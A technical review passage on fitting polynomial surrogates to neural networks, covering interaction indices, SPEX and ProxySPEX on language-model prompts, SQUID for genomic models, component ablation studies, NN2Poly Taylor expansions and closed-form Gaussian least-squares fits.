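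Older proposals added other axioms. The Shapley interaction index gives up efficiency, and the Shapley-Taylor index assigns all the effects of higher products to the largest products in the model. If Tsai and colleagues replace efficiency with a rule about merging two inputs into one, they get Faith-Banzhaf, which is the equally weighted regression used for the AND above. These methods divide the three-way AND very differently:

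| Method | Each single input | Each pair | Prediction with all three on | R² over the eight settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Banzhaf (equal weights) | −1/4 | 1/2 | 7/8 | 0.86 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 | −6.6 |

Faith-Shap fits slightly worse overall in order to match the network exactly on the complete input, which seems reasonable when that is the input that needs explaining. But its axioms only govern how a pairwise model distributes the three-way effect, so the model can still include pairwise effects that the network doesn't have.

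Ordinary Shapley values make a much worse surrogate. For the AND they are 1/3 each, so the additive model built from them predicts 2/3 instead of 0 when two inputs are on. The model is exact when all inputs are off or all are on, but its R² is −0.90.

### Long prompts

A pairwise model of a 1,000-word text has 500,501 terms. A model that allows products of up to five words has about 79 million, even for a 100-word text. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing them all by assuming that only a few matter. It uses the −1/1 coding, in which the polynomial is called a Fourier expansion, and looks for the large terms with a method borrowed from error-correcting codes.

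Each query hides some of the words and keeps the rest. SPEX first runs a structured family of 256 such masks. These masks can't separate all the terms, so they give 256 sums of terms. If few terms are large, most sums contain at most one large term. To identify it, SPEX runs the family again with a known set of words switched between kept and hidden. A term changes sign if that set contains an odd number of its words. Over many repeats, the pattern of signs identifies the term, and the error-correcting code lets SPEX read the pattern even if some signs are wrong. SPEX then subtracts the term from the sums and looks for the next one. It does all this with three different families of masks.

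Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In the first, DistilBERT, a small language model, classified film reviews, and the output was the logit for "positive". The other two, DROP and HotpotQA, are question-answering tasks on which they ran a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The output there was a measure of how readily the model would still produce its original answer. The inputs were words, except in HotpotQA, where they were whole sentences. These are some of the R² values to the network on 10,000 fresh random masks per text:

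| Task and input length | Additive | All pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | – | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
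| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

The pairwise model here is the equally weighted one. On inputs of 32 to 63 words or sentences, it does nearly as well as SPEX or slightly better, so most of the gain over an additive model comes from pairs. On the short HotpotQA inputs, however, adding triples raised the R² from 0.63 to 0.77, and adding products of four raised it to 0.84. This makes sense for questions whose answers can depend on up to three sentences.

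The comparison stops at 63 inputs because Kang and colleagues found the full pairwise regression too slow beyond that. Longer inputs would also have left too little data to fit it. A pairwise model of 127 words has 8,129 terms, and SPEX's budget at that length is 31,488 queries, or about four per term. At 1,000 words the budget is 43,008 queries, less than a tenth of the number of terms.

The perfect score on the shortest reviews, which have 8 to 11 words, is less impressive than it looks, because the nominal budget is 16,128 queries and even 11 words have only 2,048 possible masks. The result for the longest reviews is more informative. SPEX explained 71% of the variance there with an average of 82 terms, so most of the words have no coefficient.

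All these scores measure accuracy on texts with about half of the words missing, which readers of reviews never see. A random mask of a 1,000-word review nearly always leaves between 450 and 550 words, so a high R² over such masks doesn't guarantee that the polynomial is accurate when only one or two words are missing. SHAP's coefficients are designed to add up correctly for the complete text, not to predict the output for half of it. This partly explains its very poor scores in the same tests, which fell to −17 on the longest reviews.

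Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to study wrong answers to a modified trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle. In their version, the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, and the model is asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. The surrogate had a negative four-way term for "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley", meaning that those words together pushed towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the usual version of the puzzle, which is plausible, but the term alone doesn't show this. For the Llama model, many words in the puzzle's last sentence, which mentions not having stretched, had negative coefficients. Deleting that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%.

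#### Boosted trees as an intermediate step

Tens of thousands of queries per text take a lot of compute on a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reach the same R² with about a tenth as many queries. They query the model on random masks, fit boosted decision trees to the outputs, and convert the trees into a polynomial.

Each tree can be converted exactly into a polynomial. A tree that splits once on $x$ and returns $a$ when $x$ is off and $b$ when $x$ is on is the polynomial $a + (b-a)x$. A further split replaces $a$ or $b$ with another expression of the same kind, so a tree three splits deep contains products of at most three inputs. Boosting adds many trees together, so their polynomials are added too. ProxySPEX then keeps only the largest terms, and can re-estimate their coefficients by regression. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the fit in the two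 tasks where Butler and colleagues checked. The method cut total running time by a factor of about three for DistilBERT and about five for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. It cut the number of queries by a larger factor.

Trees work well here because the large terms tend to be nested. If the product of three words had a large coefficient in the −1/1 coding, the products of two of those words usually did too. In samples from two tasks, dropping one word from one of the largest terms SPEX found gave another of the largest terms more than 80% of the time. Trees are built one split at a time, so they find nested terms easily. They did poorly on simulated functions made only of random five-way products, which contain no smaller terms.

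A network that responded only to whole phrases would also look perfectly nested, so this nesting doesn't show that the shorter combinations have effects of their own. A five-way AND, for example, does nothing until all five words are present, but in the −1/1 coding it has 31 terms besides the constant, one for every combination of its words, with equal coefficients.

### Mutated DNA and a fitted output curve

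DNA has four possible letters at each position, so an analyst uses four on/off inputs per position, of which exactly one is on. Changing a letter switches one input off and another on. There are three ways to change the letter at one position and nine ways to change both letters in a pair of positions. A 200-letter sequence therefore has 600 single effects and 179,100 pairwise ones.

*Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, preprint, November 2023) fits such polynomials to networks that predict how active a stretch of DNA is. Its method, SQUID, imitates a multiplex assay of variant effects (MAVE), a laboratory experiment in which biologists make thousands of mutated versions of a sequence and measure each one. SQUID makes the mutated versions in a computer and uses the network's predictions as the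 measurements. By default it creates a library of 100,000 sequences, mutating each letter with a probability of 10%. A local library consists of mutated versions of one natural sequence. A global library places mutated versions of a short element into random surrounding DNA, which helps to show what the element does regardless of its neighbours.

SQUID's 10% mutation rate keeps the queries much closer to the original than SPEX's half-hidden texts, but it gives less information about pairs. Two given words are both missing from a quarter of SPEX's queries, while two given letters are both mutated in only 1% of a SQUID library, or 1,000 of 100,000 sequences. If the three alternative letters at each position are equally likely, only about 111 sequences contain any particular pair of changes.

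SQUID fits its surrogate with MAVE-NN, software written for the laboratory assays. The surrogate has the form

$$g(x) = h(\phi(x))$$

where $\phi$ is an additive or pairwise polynomial and $h$ is a curve made of S-shaped pieces. The software estimates both together, along with a description of how the network's outputs scatter around the curve. This scatter comes from the parts of the network function that the surrogate can't express.

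#### Why the curve matters

Many biological outputs have a floor. Suppose an intact protein-binding site gives an output of 10, each mutation takes away 6, and the output can't go below 0. One mutation leaves 4 and two leave 0. A pairwise model of the raw output would report an interaction of 0 − 4 − 4 + 10 = 2 between every pair of positions. With a curve that flattens out at zero, an additive $\phi$ describes the same outputs without any interactions. (The effect is the same as with an additive logit, which shows interactions once the analyst converts it to a probability.)

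Seitz and colleagues found this pattern in ResidualBind-32, a network that predicts how accessible DNA is in human cells. Proteins called AP-1 bind to the seven letters TGAGTCA. In a representative sequence, nearly any combination of two or more mutations in those letters lowered the network's prediction to near the background level. The surrogate with a fitted curve captured this, but an additive ridge regression without one did not. Over 50 sequences, the surrogates with a curve had significantly higher R² values. This R² is a squared correlation, so unlike the R² to the network used so far, it doesn't fall when a surrogate's predictions are all too high or too low by the same amount.

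The curve can also hide interactions. For example, the surrogate reproduces all eight outputs of the three-way AND with no product terms if $\phi = x_1+x_2+x_3$ and $h$ rises steeply from 0 to 1 as $\phi$ goes from 2 to 3. The same function can therefore appear as one triple product, three pairwise effects, or three additive effects followed by a threshold. The outputs alone can't determine which best describes the network.

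Some interactions remain after any such change of scale. If an input raises the output in some settings and lowers it in others, an additive score followed by a curve that only rises cannot reproduce this pattern. For example, "not" in the invented classifier lowers the logit on its own but raises it when "bad" is present.

#### The benchmarks

Seitz and colleagues mostly judged SQUID by its consistency. For each of several proteins, they took 50 natural sequences that contained the protein's usual binding site and scored every letter with each explanation method. They measured how far each sequence's scores were from the average over all 50. SQUID's scores varied less than those from *in silico* mutagenesis, which changes one letter at a time, or saliency maps, which use the network's gradient. SQUID also did better than the methods previously used on two other networks, one for mouse DNA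 and one for fly DNA.

Another test used a network trained to recognise binding sites of the human protein GABPA, saved after 11 passes through the training data and again after 211. By the 211th pass, the network fitted its training data almost perfectly, but its performance on other data had stopped improving. On 100 test sequences, SQUID's explanations changed less between the two versions than those of three other methods.

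Both tests favor consistent methods, even if their scores are wrong. A method that returned the same scores for every sequence would get a perfect result in the first test. SQUID averages over 100,000 variants, so it was likely to be more consistent than a gradient taken at a single point. That is an advantage if the differences between sequences are noise, as Seitz and colleagues think most of them are, but a disadvantage if the network does treat the same site differently in different surroundings. The comparison of surrogates with and without the curve is better evidence that SQUID describes the network, because it scores the surrogates against the network's outputs.

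Seitz and colleagues also report that SQUID improved predictions of the effects of single-letter variants and that its pairwise surrogates can measure interactions within and between regulatory elements.

### Switching off parts of a network

The on/off variables can also represent parts of the network. The polynomial then predicts how well the network performs on the same data when different combinations of parts are switched off. Its coefficients refer to components inside the network, unlike those of a polynomial in the network's inputs.

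Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the components that pass information between positions in the text. The model has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, and they studied three layers at a time, or 96 heads. For each group, they switched off 5,000 random sets of heads and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. They then used the surrogate to choose which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the reduced models were more accurate than both those chosen with an additive lasso and the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions, particularly between heads in the same layer, made up a larger share of the surrogate in the later layers.

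Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, compared additive and pairwise models using DNABERT-2, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of DNA sequences. Each row of weights in a layer computes one number in that layer's output. They chose ten rows that produced unusually large values, suppressed them in various combinations, and measured how much the network's loss (its average error) rose. They did this once with the weights halved and once with the weights set to zero.

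Removing one row raised the loss by 0.022 and removing another raised it by 0.006, but removing both raised it by 2.040. Testing the rows one at a time would have made both seem unimportant.

To see whether pairs mattered more widely, Tzanakakis and colleagues fitted ridge regressions to 78 combinations of the ten rows, used 20 more to choose the penalty, and tested on another 20:

| Model | Held-out R², weights halved | Held-out R², weights set to zero |
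|---|---|---|
| Additive (10 terms) | 0.517 | 0.581 |
| Pairwise (55 terms) | 0.888 | 0.790 |

With the weights halved, adding up the ten separately measured effects gave an R² of −0.02, so even a fitted additive model was a large improvement. The pairwise model ranked the pair found earlier as the strongest of the 45 pairs, although none of the 118 combinations consisted of exactly those two rows.

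The pairwise model's advantage is unlikely to be due to a lucky split of the data. Tzanakakis and colleagues split the combinations in 100 other ways, and the pairwise model had the smaller average error every time. Its R² is much less certain. When the weights were set to zero, R² ranged from 0.49 to 0.88 over the middle 95% of the splits, which isn't surprising for a model with 55 coefficients fitted to 78 cases.

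The pairwise terms also depend on how strongly the experimenter suppresses the rows. If the product term held for partial suppression, halving both rows in the strongest pair would produce a quarter of the interaction from removing both, or about 0.50, but the measured value was 0.05. A polynomial fitted to on/off inputs describes only those two states, so the analyst has to fit another one for each strength.

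Another of their experiments found an interaction that no rescaling could remove. In one layer of the text model SmolLM2-1.7B, removing one row raised the loss by 287%, removing another raised it by 2%, and removing both raised it by only 2%. Removing the second row does slight harm on its own but prevents nearly all the damage from removing the first. The DNABERT-2 pair is less clear-cut because an additive score followed by a steep curve could produce its four loss values, as it could for the AND.

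The DNABERT-2 regressions cover only ten of the network's thousands of rows, chosen because they were extreme. Ten rows have 1,013 combinations of two or more, and the study measured 118 of them on a single task. The regressions include no three-row terms, so interactions among three rows may explain some of the variance that the pairwise model does not. Tzanakakis and colleagues repeated the analysis on six rows of the text model Phi-3 but left the model's response to full removal unresolved. They present the DNABERT-2 interaction only as proof that such cases exist.

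## Deriving the polynomial from the weights by Taylor expansion

An analyst who has a network's weights can calculate a polynomial from them without running any queries. The calculation uses the Taylor series of the activation function, an infinite polynomial that matches the function near a chosen point. For tanh, an S-shaped activation function with outputs between −1 and 1, the series around zero is

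$$\tanh(u) = u - \frac{u^3}{3} + \frac{2u^5}{15} - \frac{17u^7}{315} + \cdots$$

Apart from its activation functions, a feed-forward network consists of multiplication by fixed weights and addition. Replacing every activation function with the first few terms of its Taylor series therefore makes the whole network a polynomial in its inputs.

*Polynomial Regression As an Alternative to Neural Nets* (Cheng, Khomtchouk and colleagues, 2018) argued informally that neural networks are in essence a form of polynomial regression. *Towards a mathematical framework to inform Neural Network modelling via Polynomial Regression* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into an explicit formula for networks with one hidden layer. The same group then extended the formula to any number of layers in a method called *NN2Poly*, which they first posted in 2021 and published in a journal in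 2023.

### One neuron

Take a single unit that computes $\tanh(0.5 + 0.3x_1 + 0.2x_2)$. The sum inside the brackets is the unit's potential, $u$, and the constant 0.5 is its bias. Replacing tanh with $u - u^3/3$ and multiplying out gives

$$0.458 + 0.225x_1 + 0.150x_2 - 0.045x_1^2 - 0.060x_1x_2 - 0.020x_2^2 + \text{cubic terms}$$

The product $x_1x_2$ comes only from $u^3$, where its coefficient is 6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.18. Dividing by −3 gives −0.060. The bias is one of the factors, so a unit with zero bias would have no $x_1x_2$ term.

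When both inputs are zero, the true second derivative of the unit with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ is −0.044, so the expansion overstates the interaction by more than a third. This happens because the series is most accurate at $u = 0$, but the potential is 0.5 when both inputs are zero. With inputs between −1 and 1, the potential reaches zero only in the corner where both inputs are −1, and the polynomial is exact there. In the opposite corner, where $u = 1$, the polynomial gives 0.67 instead of 0.76.

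More terms help in this case. The fifth-order series gives an $x_1x_2$ coefficient of −0.040, and the seventh-order series gives −0.044.

### From one layer to the next

NN2Poly repeats this calculation through the network:

1. Each unit in the first hidden layer receives a weighted sum of the inputs, which is a polynomial of degree one.
2. The program puts that polynomial into the shortened Taylor series, multiplies it out and collects like terms. The result is the unit's output polynomial.
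3. Each unit in the next layer receives a weighted sum of these output polynomials, so the program adds them up coefficient by coefficient.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat up to the final layer, whose weighted sum is the surrogate. A classifier has one such polynomial for each logit.

Step 2 is harder after the first layer, because the unit's input already contains squares and products. Let $b^{\text{in}}_k$ be the coefficients of the polynomial entering a unit, $\sigma$ its activation function, and $q$ the order of the Taylor series. The coefficient of a particular product of inputs, $t$, in the unit's output is

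$$b^{\text{out}}_t = \sum_{n=0}^{q} \frac{\sigma^{(n)}(0)}{n!} \sum_{\mathbf{n}\,\in\,\pi(t,n)} \frac{n!}{n_1!\,n_2!\cdots} \prod_k \left(b^{\text{in}}_k\right)^{n_k}$$

Here $\sigma^{(n)}(0)$ is the $n$th derivative of the activation function at zero. The set $\pi(t,n)$ contains every way of choosing $n$ terms of the incoming polynomial that multiply to give $t$, and $n_k$ is the number of times a choice uses term $k$. The fraction is the number of orders in which those terms can appear.

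To list the choices, NN2Poly writes each product as a multiset, a collection that can contain the same element more than once. For example, $x_1^2x_2$ becomes {1, 1, 2}. There are four ways to divide this multiset into parts, and each part stands for one term of the incoming polynomial. The intercept, $b_0$, can fill any places left over, since multiplying by a constant doesn't change which inputs appear. For the cube in the tanh series, the contributions are:

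| Partition of {1, 1, 2} | Contribution to the cube |
|---|---|
| {1, 1, 2} | $3b_0^2b_{112}$ |
| {1}, {1, 2} | $6b_0b_1b_{12}$ |
| {2}, {1, 1} | $6b_0b_2b_{11}$ |
| {1}, {1}, {2} | $3b_1^2b_2$ |

With a third-order series, the new coefficient of $x_1^2x_2$ is the old one, $b_{112}$, minus a third of the sum of these four contributions.

The lists grow quickly. The multiset for $x_1^2x_2x_3$ already has 11 partitions. Monomials such as $x_1^2x_2$ and $x_3^2x_5$ have the same pattern of exponents, so the program lists the partitions once per pattern and relabels the inputs.

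### Limiting the degree

Each layer multiplies the degree of the polynomial by the order of the series. A third-order series in each of four hidden layers gives a polynomial of degree 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. With five inputs, that polynomial has about 35 million terms.

Morala and colleagues therefore set a maximum degree and discard all higher-degree terms at every layer. With a maximum of three, the five-input polynomial has 56 terms. They expect the discarded coefficients to be close to zero when the network has learned a simple relationship.

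Discarding the terms above the chosen degree at every layer doesn't change the coefficients that remain, because multiplying two terms never produces one of lower degree than either. Least squares, by contrast, adjusts the remaining terms to make up for the missing ones. Cutting $x^3$ to degree two leaves zero everywhere, whereas least squares would fit a sloping line.

As the order of the series rises, the remaining coefficients approach those of the network's Taylor polynomial around zero input, provided the series converges at every unit's potential at that input. NN2Poly's surrogate therefore describes the network around the centre of its inputs. The calculation uses no reference distribution, so the analyst still has to check how well the polynomial fits the inputs the network will receive.

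### Keeping the potentials small

The expansion fails when potentials are too large. Sanchirico, Jiao and Nataraj (2020) note in *AMITE* that the Taylor series of tanh is valid only for potentials between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$ (about ±1.57). Beyond that range, adding terms makes the approximation worse. At $u = 2$, tanh is 0.96, but the third-order series gives −0.67 and the seventh-order series gives −3.31.

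The earlier paper by Morala and colleagues simulated 500 networks with a single hidden layer for each setting. A higher-order series slightly lowered the average error but made the errors vary much more. Scaling the inputs to [−1, 1] worked better than scaling them to [0, 1], probably because it kept the potentials closer to zero.

NN2Poly solves this by restricting the weights during training. For every hidden unit, the absolute values of the weights and the bias must add up to 1 (this sum is the l1-norm of the unit's weight vector). If every input lies between −1 and 1, the unit's potential then does too. Tanh keeps the output in the same range, so the next layer's potentials also stay between −1 and 1. The final layer needs no restriction because it has no activation function to expand. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, doesn't guarantee this range for later layers, since its output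 reaches 1.31 at a potential of 1.

The restriction makes the series converge, but a short series can still be inaccurate. The unit in the example meets the restriction exactly (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1), but its third-order expansion is off by 0.09 in one corner. The seventh-order series reduces that error to about 0.02.

*nn2poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2024) describes an R package that applies the restriction more loosely. After each batch of training data, it scales any hidden unit's weights back to a norm of 1 if they exceed it. The package also offers a limit on the l2-norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights. This limit is much weaker, because it allows a unit with 100 inputs to have a potential as large as 10. Morala and Ucar released an updated version of the package in July 2026 (*Neural Network Weights Transformation into Polynomial Coefficients*).

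#### What the restriction costs

Training is slower. In the R package's regression example, the training error stayed flat for about the first 200 of 900 passes through the data before it started to fall.

The restriction also changes what kind of function the network computes. A tanh unit under this limit can output at most 0.76. If the biases are zero, the maximum falls to 0.64 in the second hidden layer and 0.57 in the third. Signals therefore tend to shrink as they pass through the network and stay in the nearly linear part of tanh. Morala and colleagues observed this shrinkage. They also report that the polynomial matches a restricted network perfectly when its weights are random, which would make sense if such a network is almost linear. To learn a curved relationship, the network has to combine the slight curvature of its tanh units and amplify the result in the unrestricted final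 layer.

So the restriction improves the fit partly by making the network itself more like a low-degree polynomial. This is fine for someone who wants an interpretable network and can choose how to train it, but much less useful for someone who has to explain an existing one. Rescaling the trained weights would change the network's outputs, and retraining under the restriction would produce a different network, whose polynomial might not describe the original.

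### Results on simulated data

The clearest demonstration in the NN2Poly paper uses data generated from $4X_1 - 3X_2X_3$ with a little noise. Morala and colleagues drew 500 cases with normally distributed inputs, scaled them to [−1, 1], and trained two networks on them. Both had three hidden layers of 100 tanh units, but only one had restricted weights. NN2Poly then produced a degree-three polynomial for each network. On the test cases, the polynomial's predictions closely matched the network's only when the weights were restricted. The unrestricted network's potentials also spread further from zero in the deeper layers.

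They also trained ten restricted networks on this data and averaged the polynomials. The two largest coefficients belonged to $x_2x_3$ and $x_1$, the two terms in the generating equation. The coefficient of $x_2x_3$ was the larger, although it is the smaller in the generating equation, because scaling the data multiplies a product's coefficient by two scale factors and a single input's by one.

A larger simulation used random quadratics in five inputs, with 500 cases each. The networks had one, three, five or seven hidden layers and used tanh, softplus or the sigmoid, which is S-shaped like tanh. All had restricted weights, and the Taylor series were of order eight. The squared difference between polynomial and network was low for tanh networks but rose with depth. It was lower for softplus and sigmoid networks and fell with depth, but these networks had trouble learning the data.

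The low errors for softplus and sigmoid are therefore only weak evidence of a good fit. If a network has learned little, its output may hardly vary, and even a constant would approximate it with a small squared error. Computing R² against the network's output would have shown whether the polynomials captured any of its variation.

### Boston Housing and Covertype

Morala and colleagues also applied NN2Poly to the Boston Housing data, which describes 506 areas by 13 inputs, to predict median home value. They trained ten restricted networks with three hidden layers of 100 tanh units and computed polynomials of degree three. They show close agreement between one network's predictions and its polynomial's in a scatter plot, but give no numerical score. On average, the most important coefficients were for the share of lower-status residents, the number of rooms, the crime rate and the distance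 to employment centres. Of these, only the coefficient for the number of rooms was positive.

Each of these polynomials has 560 coefficients, more than the 404 training cases, so a regression on the network's outputs for those cases alone could not have determined every coefficient. NN2Poly needs no cases to calculate them.

The second dataset, Covertype, has 581,012 patches of forest in Colorado, and the task is to predict which of seven types of forest grows there from 54 inputs. The network was right on 71.7% of the test cases. Morala and colleagues computed polynomials for its seven logits, converted them into class predictions, and compared these with the network's:

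| Maximum degree | Terms per class | Same class as the network | Mean squared error, spruce/fir logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 99.342% | 0.0045 |
| 2 | 1,540 | 99.339% | 0.0044 |
| 3 | 29,260 | 95.311% | 0.0501 |

The polynomials reproduce nearly all of the network's decisions with only 55 terms per class, so the network must have been close to a linear classifier. The result is therefore little evidence of how NN2Poly would perform on a network with strong interactions.

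Surprisingly, adding cubic terms made the match worse. Morala and colleagues point out that a higher-order expansion can be accurate over a wider range but that its error grows faster outside that range. The coding of the inputs may have contributed. Forty inputs are on/off indicators for soil type, and exactly one is on in each case, so after scaling to [−1, 1] the other 39 equal −1. The real cases therefore lie near the edges of the input range, while the polynomial is most accurate near the centre.

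One coefficient gives a useful hint about why the network did not predict aspen forest for any test case. The aspen polynomial has a negative coefficient for elevation, although aspen is typical of high plains and mountains. The table of the network's predictions already shows the failure itself.

### Third-order terms that are not in the data

In the R package paper, Morala and colleagues trained a restricted network with three hidden layers of tanh units on data from

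$$Y = 2 - 2X_1 + 5X_2X_3 + 3X_4$$

The polynomial had a large positive coefficient for $x_2x_3$ and smaller ones with the right signs for $x_1$ and $x_4$. But some third-order terms also stood out, including $x_2x_3x_4$, $x_1x_2x_3$ and $x_2x_3^2$. Morala and colleagues attribute these to spurious relationships that the network learned, but they show no test that would distinguish this explanation from an error in the expansion.

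Scaling the data can't explain the terms that stand out, because a quadratic stays quadratic after scaling. A short Taylor series could distort the coefficients, as it did for the single neuron, but with restricted weights and a series of order seven or eight, the distortion is probably too small to explain these terms. They are more likely to be in the network function itself.

Tanh units can't multiply two inputs exactly, so they approximate a product by combining curves. *Understanding Two-Layer Neural Networks with Smooth Activation Functions* (2025) analyses this kind of construction. Each unit contributes a Taylor polynomial and a remainder. Weights that combine the polynomials into the desired one still leave the remainders as error, and this error doesn't mean the network found a false pattern in the data.

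The particular extra terms suggest a more specific explanation, that they come from the curvature of tanh. Suppose a unit in a later layer receives a multiple of $-2x_1 + 5x_2x_3 + 3x_4$ and applies tanh, which is slightly curved over the range of that input. The curvature adds a multiple of the square of that sum, which contains $30x_2x_3x_4$ and $-20x_1x_2x_3$, the same two three-input products that appeared in the polynomial. If this explanation is right, the extra terms would appear even if the data contained no noise.

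An analyst could check this by querying the network. To test $x_2x_3x_4$, they would set each of these inputs to $+h$ or $-h$ for a small $h$, keep the others at zero, and run the network on all eight combinations. They would then multiply each output by the product of the three inputs' signs, add up the results and divide by $8h^3$, which estimates the coefficient without using the expansion. If this estimate agrees with the polynomial's coefficient, the term is in the network. Training several networks on fresh samples would then help distinguish the two causes, since an effect of curvature should recur more consistently than an accident of one sample.

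### Other ways to expand a network

Sanchirico and colleagues developed AMITE (analytically modified integral transform expansion) to make polynomials accurate over a range the analyst chooses. They write tanh as a continuous sum of sine waves of different frequencies. A short Taylor series of a sine wave is accurate over a limited range, which is narrower for higher frequencies. AMITE leaves out the frequencies whose series would be inaccurate within the chosen range and adds up the rest to get the polynomial's coefficients. The same procedure works for ReLU with cosine waves, even though ReLU has no derivative at zero. In their tests, the polynomials for tanh and ReLU covered inputs from −20 to 20.

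AMITE also has exact formulas for the approximation error. Sanchirico and colleagues used these on networks with three to seven layers, passing a polynomial and an error interval from each layer to the next to obtain guaranteed bounds on the output, which NN2Poly does not provide.

NN2Poly's coefficient formula would work with AMITE's coefficients in place of the Taylor ones, but limiting the degree would then be dangerous. A polynomial that covers a wide range relies on large high-degree terms that mostly cancel each other. For example, AMITE's ReLU polynomial for the range ±20 would give about 75 at a potential of 20 if cut to its terms up to degree two, while the correct value is 20.

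The analyst can also keep the Taylor series but expand it around a better point. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) does this in large language models, expanding each activation function around a reference value plus the unit's bias. The method is meant to let developers release a model without revealing its original weights. For the single neuron above, a second-order expansion around 0.5 gives the correct interaction of −0.044. In a deeper network, the analyst could expand each unit around its potential when all inputs are zero. Third-order expansions would then give the network's exact Taylor coefficients up to degree three.

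*Interpreting the predictions of neural network classification* (2026) uses the size of the whole network's Taylor coefficients to measure the influence of inputs and pairs of inputs. This avoids the errors that build up when each layer's series is truncated separately, but the coefficients still describe the network only near the point of expansion. *All you need is SAMPAT* (2026) proposes a three-layer architecture that computes polynomials by design, so it needs no expansion, but this does not help with a network that has already been trained.

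A Taylor expansion around a single point is also a poor choice for ReLU networks. NN2Poly can't process them because ReLU has no derivative at zero, and an expansion within one of the network's linear pieces is itself linear, so it has no interaction terms. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) also starts from the weights but computes a least-squares fit over a distribution of inputs, which works for ReLU.

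## Exact least-squares polynomials for Gaussian inputs

A least-squares polynomial depends on the network only through the average output and the averages of the output multiplied by each input, each squared input and each product of two inputs. Fitting by query estimates these averages from samples, whereas Belrose and Rigg calculate them from the weights. Their method covers networks with one hidden layer and assumes Gaussian inputs with a known mean and covariance.

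The Gaussian assumption helps because a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian inputs is also Gaussian. Each hidden unit receives such a sum, so an average over hundreds of inputs becomes an integral over one number, the unit's potential. That integral has an exact formula for ReLU and for GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that is common in language models. For other activation functions, numerical integration can evaluate it to high precision.

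Belrose and Rigg also choose the Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so using it assumes as little as possible about the inputs beyond those two statistics. They hope the polynomial will therefore reflect the network rather than the quirks of one dataset. But real inputs usually have structure that a mean and covariance don't capture, and the network may depend on it.

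### The linear fit

Write the network as

$$f(x) = a_0 + \sum_k a_k\,\sigma(u_k), \qquad u_k = w_k\cdot x + b_k$$

where $w_k$ holds the weights into hidden unit $k$, $b_k$ is its bias, and $a_k$ is the weight from that unit to the output. If the inputs have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $C$, the least-squares linear surrogate is $\alpha + \beta\cdot x$ with

$$\beta = C^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, f), \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}[f] - \beta\cdot\mu$$

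The difficult part is the covariance between the inputs and the output. Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables, turns it into an average derivative. The density $p(z)$ of a standard normal variable has the derivative $-z\,p(z)$, so integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[z\,h(z)] = -\int h(z)\,p'(z)\,dz = \int h'(z)\,p(z)\,dz = \mathbb{E}[h'(z)]$$

For a hidden unit with many inputs, the lemma becomes $\mathrm{Cov}(x, \sigma(u_k)) = C\,w_k\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(u_k)]$. The matrix $C$ then cancels in the formula for the slope:

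$$\beta = \sum_k a_k\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(u_k)]\,w_k = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x)]$$

The slope is therefore the network's gradient averaged over the reference distribution, whereas a Taylor expansion uses the gradient at a single point.

A ReLU has a derivative of 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not, so $\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(u_k)]$ is the share of inputs on which the unit is active. If the potential has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, that share is $\Phi(m/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The coefficients of a ReLU network's linear surrogate are therefore the sum of the units' input weights, each multiplied by the unit's output weight and by the share of inputs on which it is active.

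### The quadratic fit

For a quadratic, Belrose and Rigg add the squares and products as extra columns and solve the same least-squares problem. They now need averages of the form $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)\,x_i x_j]$. To find one, they regress each input on the unit's potential:

$$x_i = c_i + d_i u + e_i$$

The remainder $e_i$ is uncorrelated with $u$, and for jointly Gaussian variables this makes it independent of $u$. Multiplying out the expressions for $x_i$ and $x_j$ leaves only integrals over $u$:

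$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)\,x_i x_j] = d_i d_j\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)u^2] + (c_i d_j + c_j d_i)\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)u] + \big(c_i c_j + \mathrm{Cov}(e_i, e_j)\big)\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)]$$

The formula in the paper multiplies $c_i c_j$ by the covariance, but the two should be added. A simple case confirms this. Let $\sigma$ always return 1, and let $x_i$ and $x_j$ be the same standard normal input, with no influence on $u$. The correct average is 1. Adding the two terms gives 0 + 1, whereas multiplying them gives 0. The sum in the paper's general theorem should also include one more power of $u$, and the paper's version of Stein's lemma holds only for inputs with a mean of zero.

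The regression also needs the averages of products of up to four inputs. When the inputs are Gaussian, these averages can be computed from the means and covariances.

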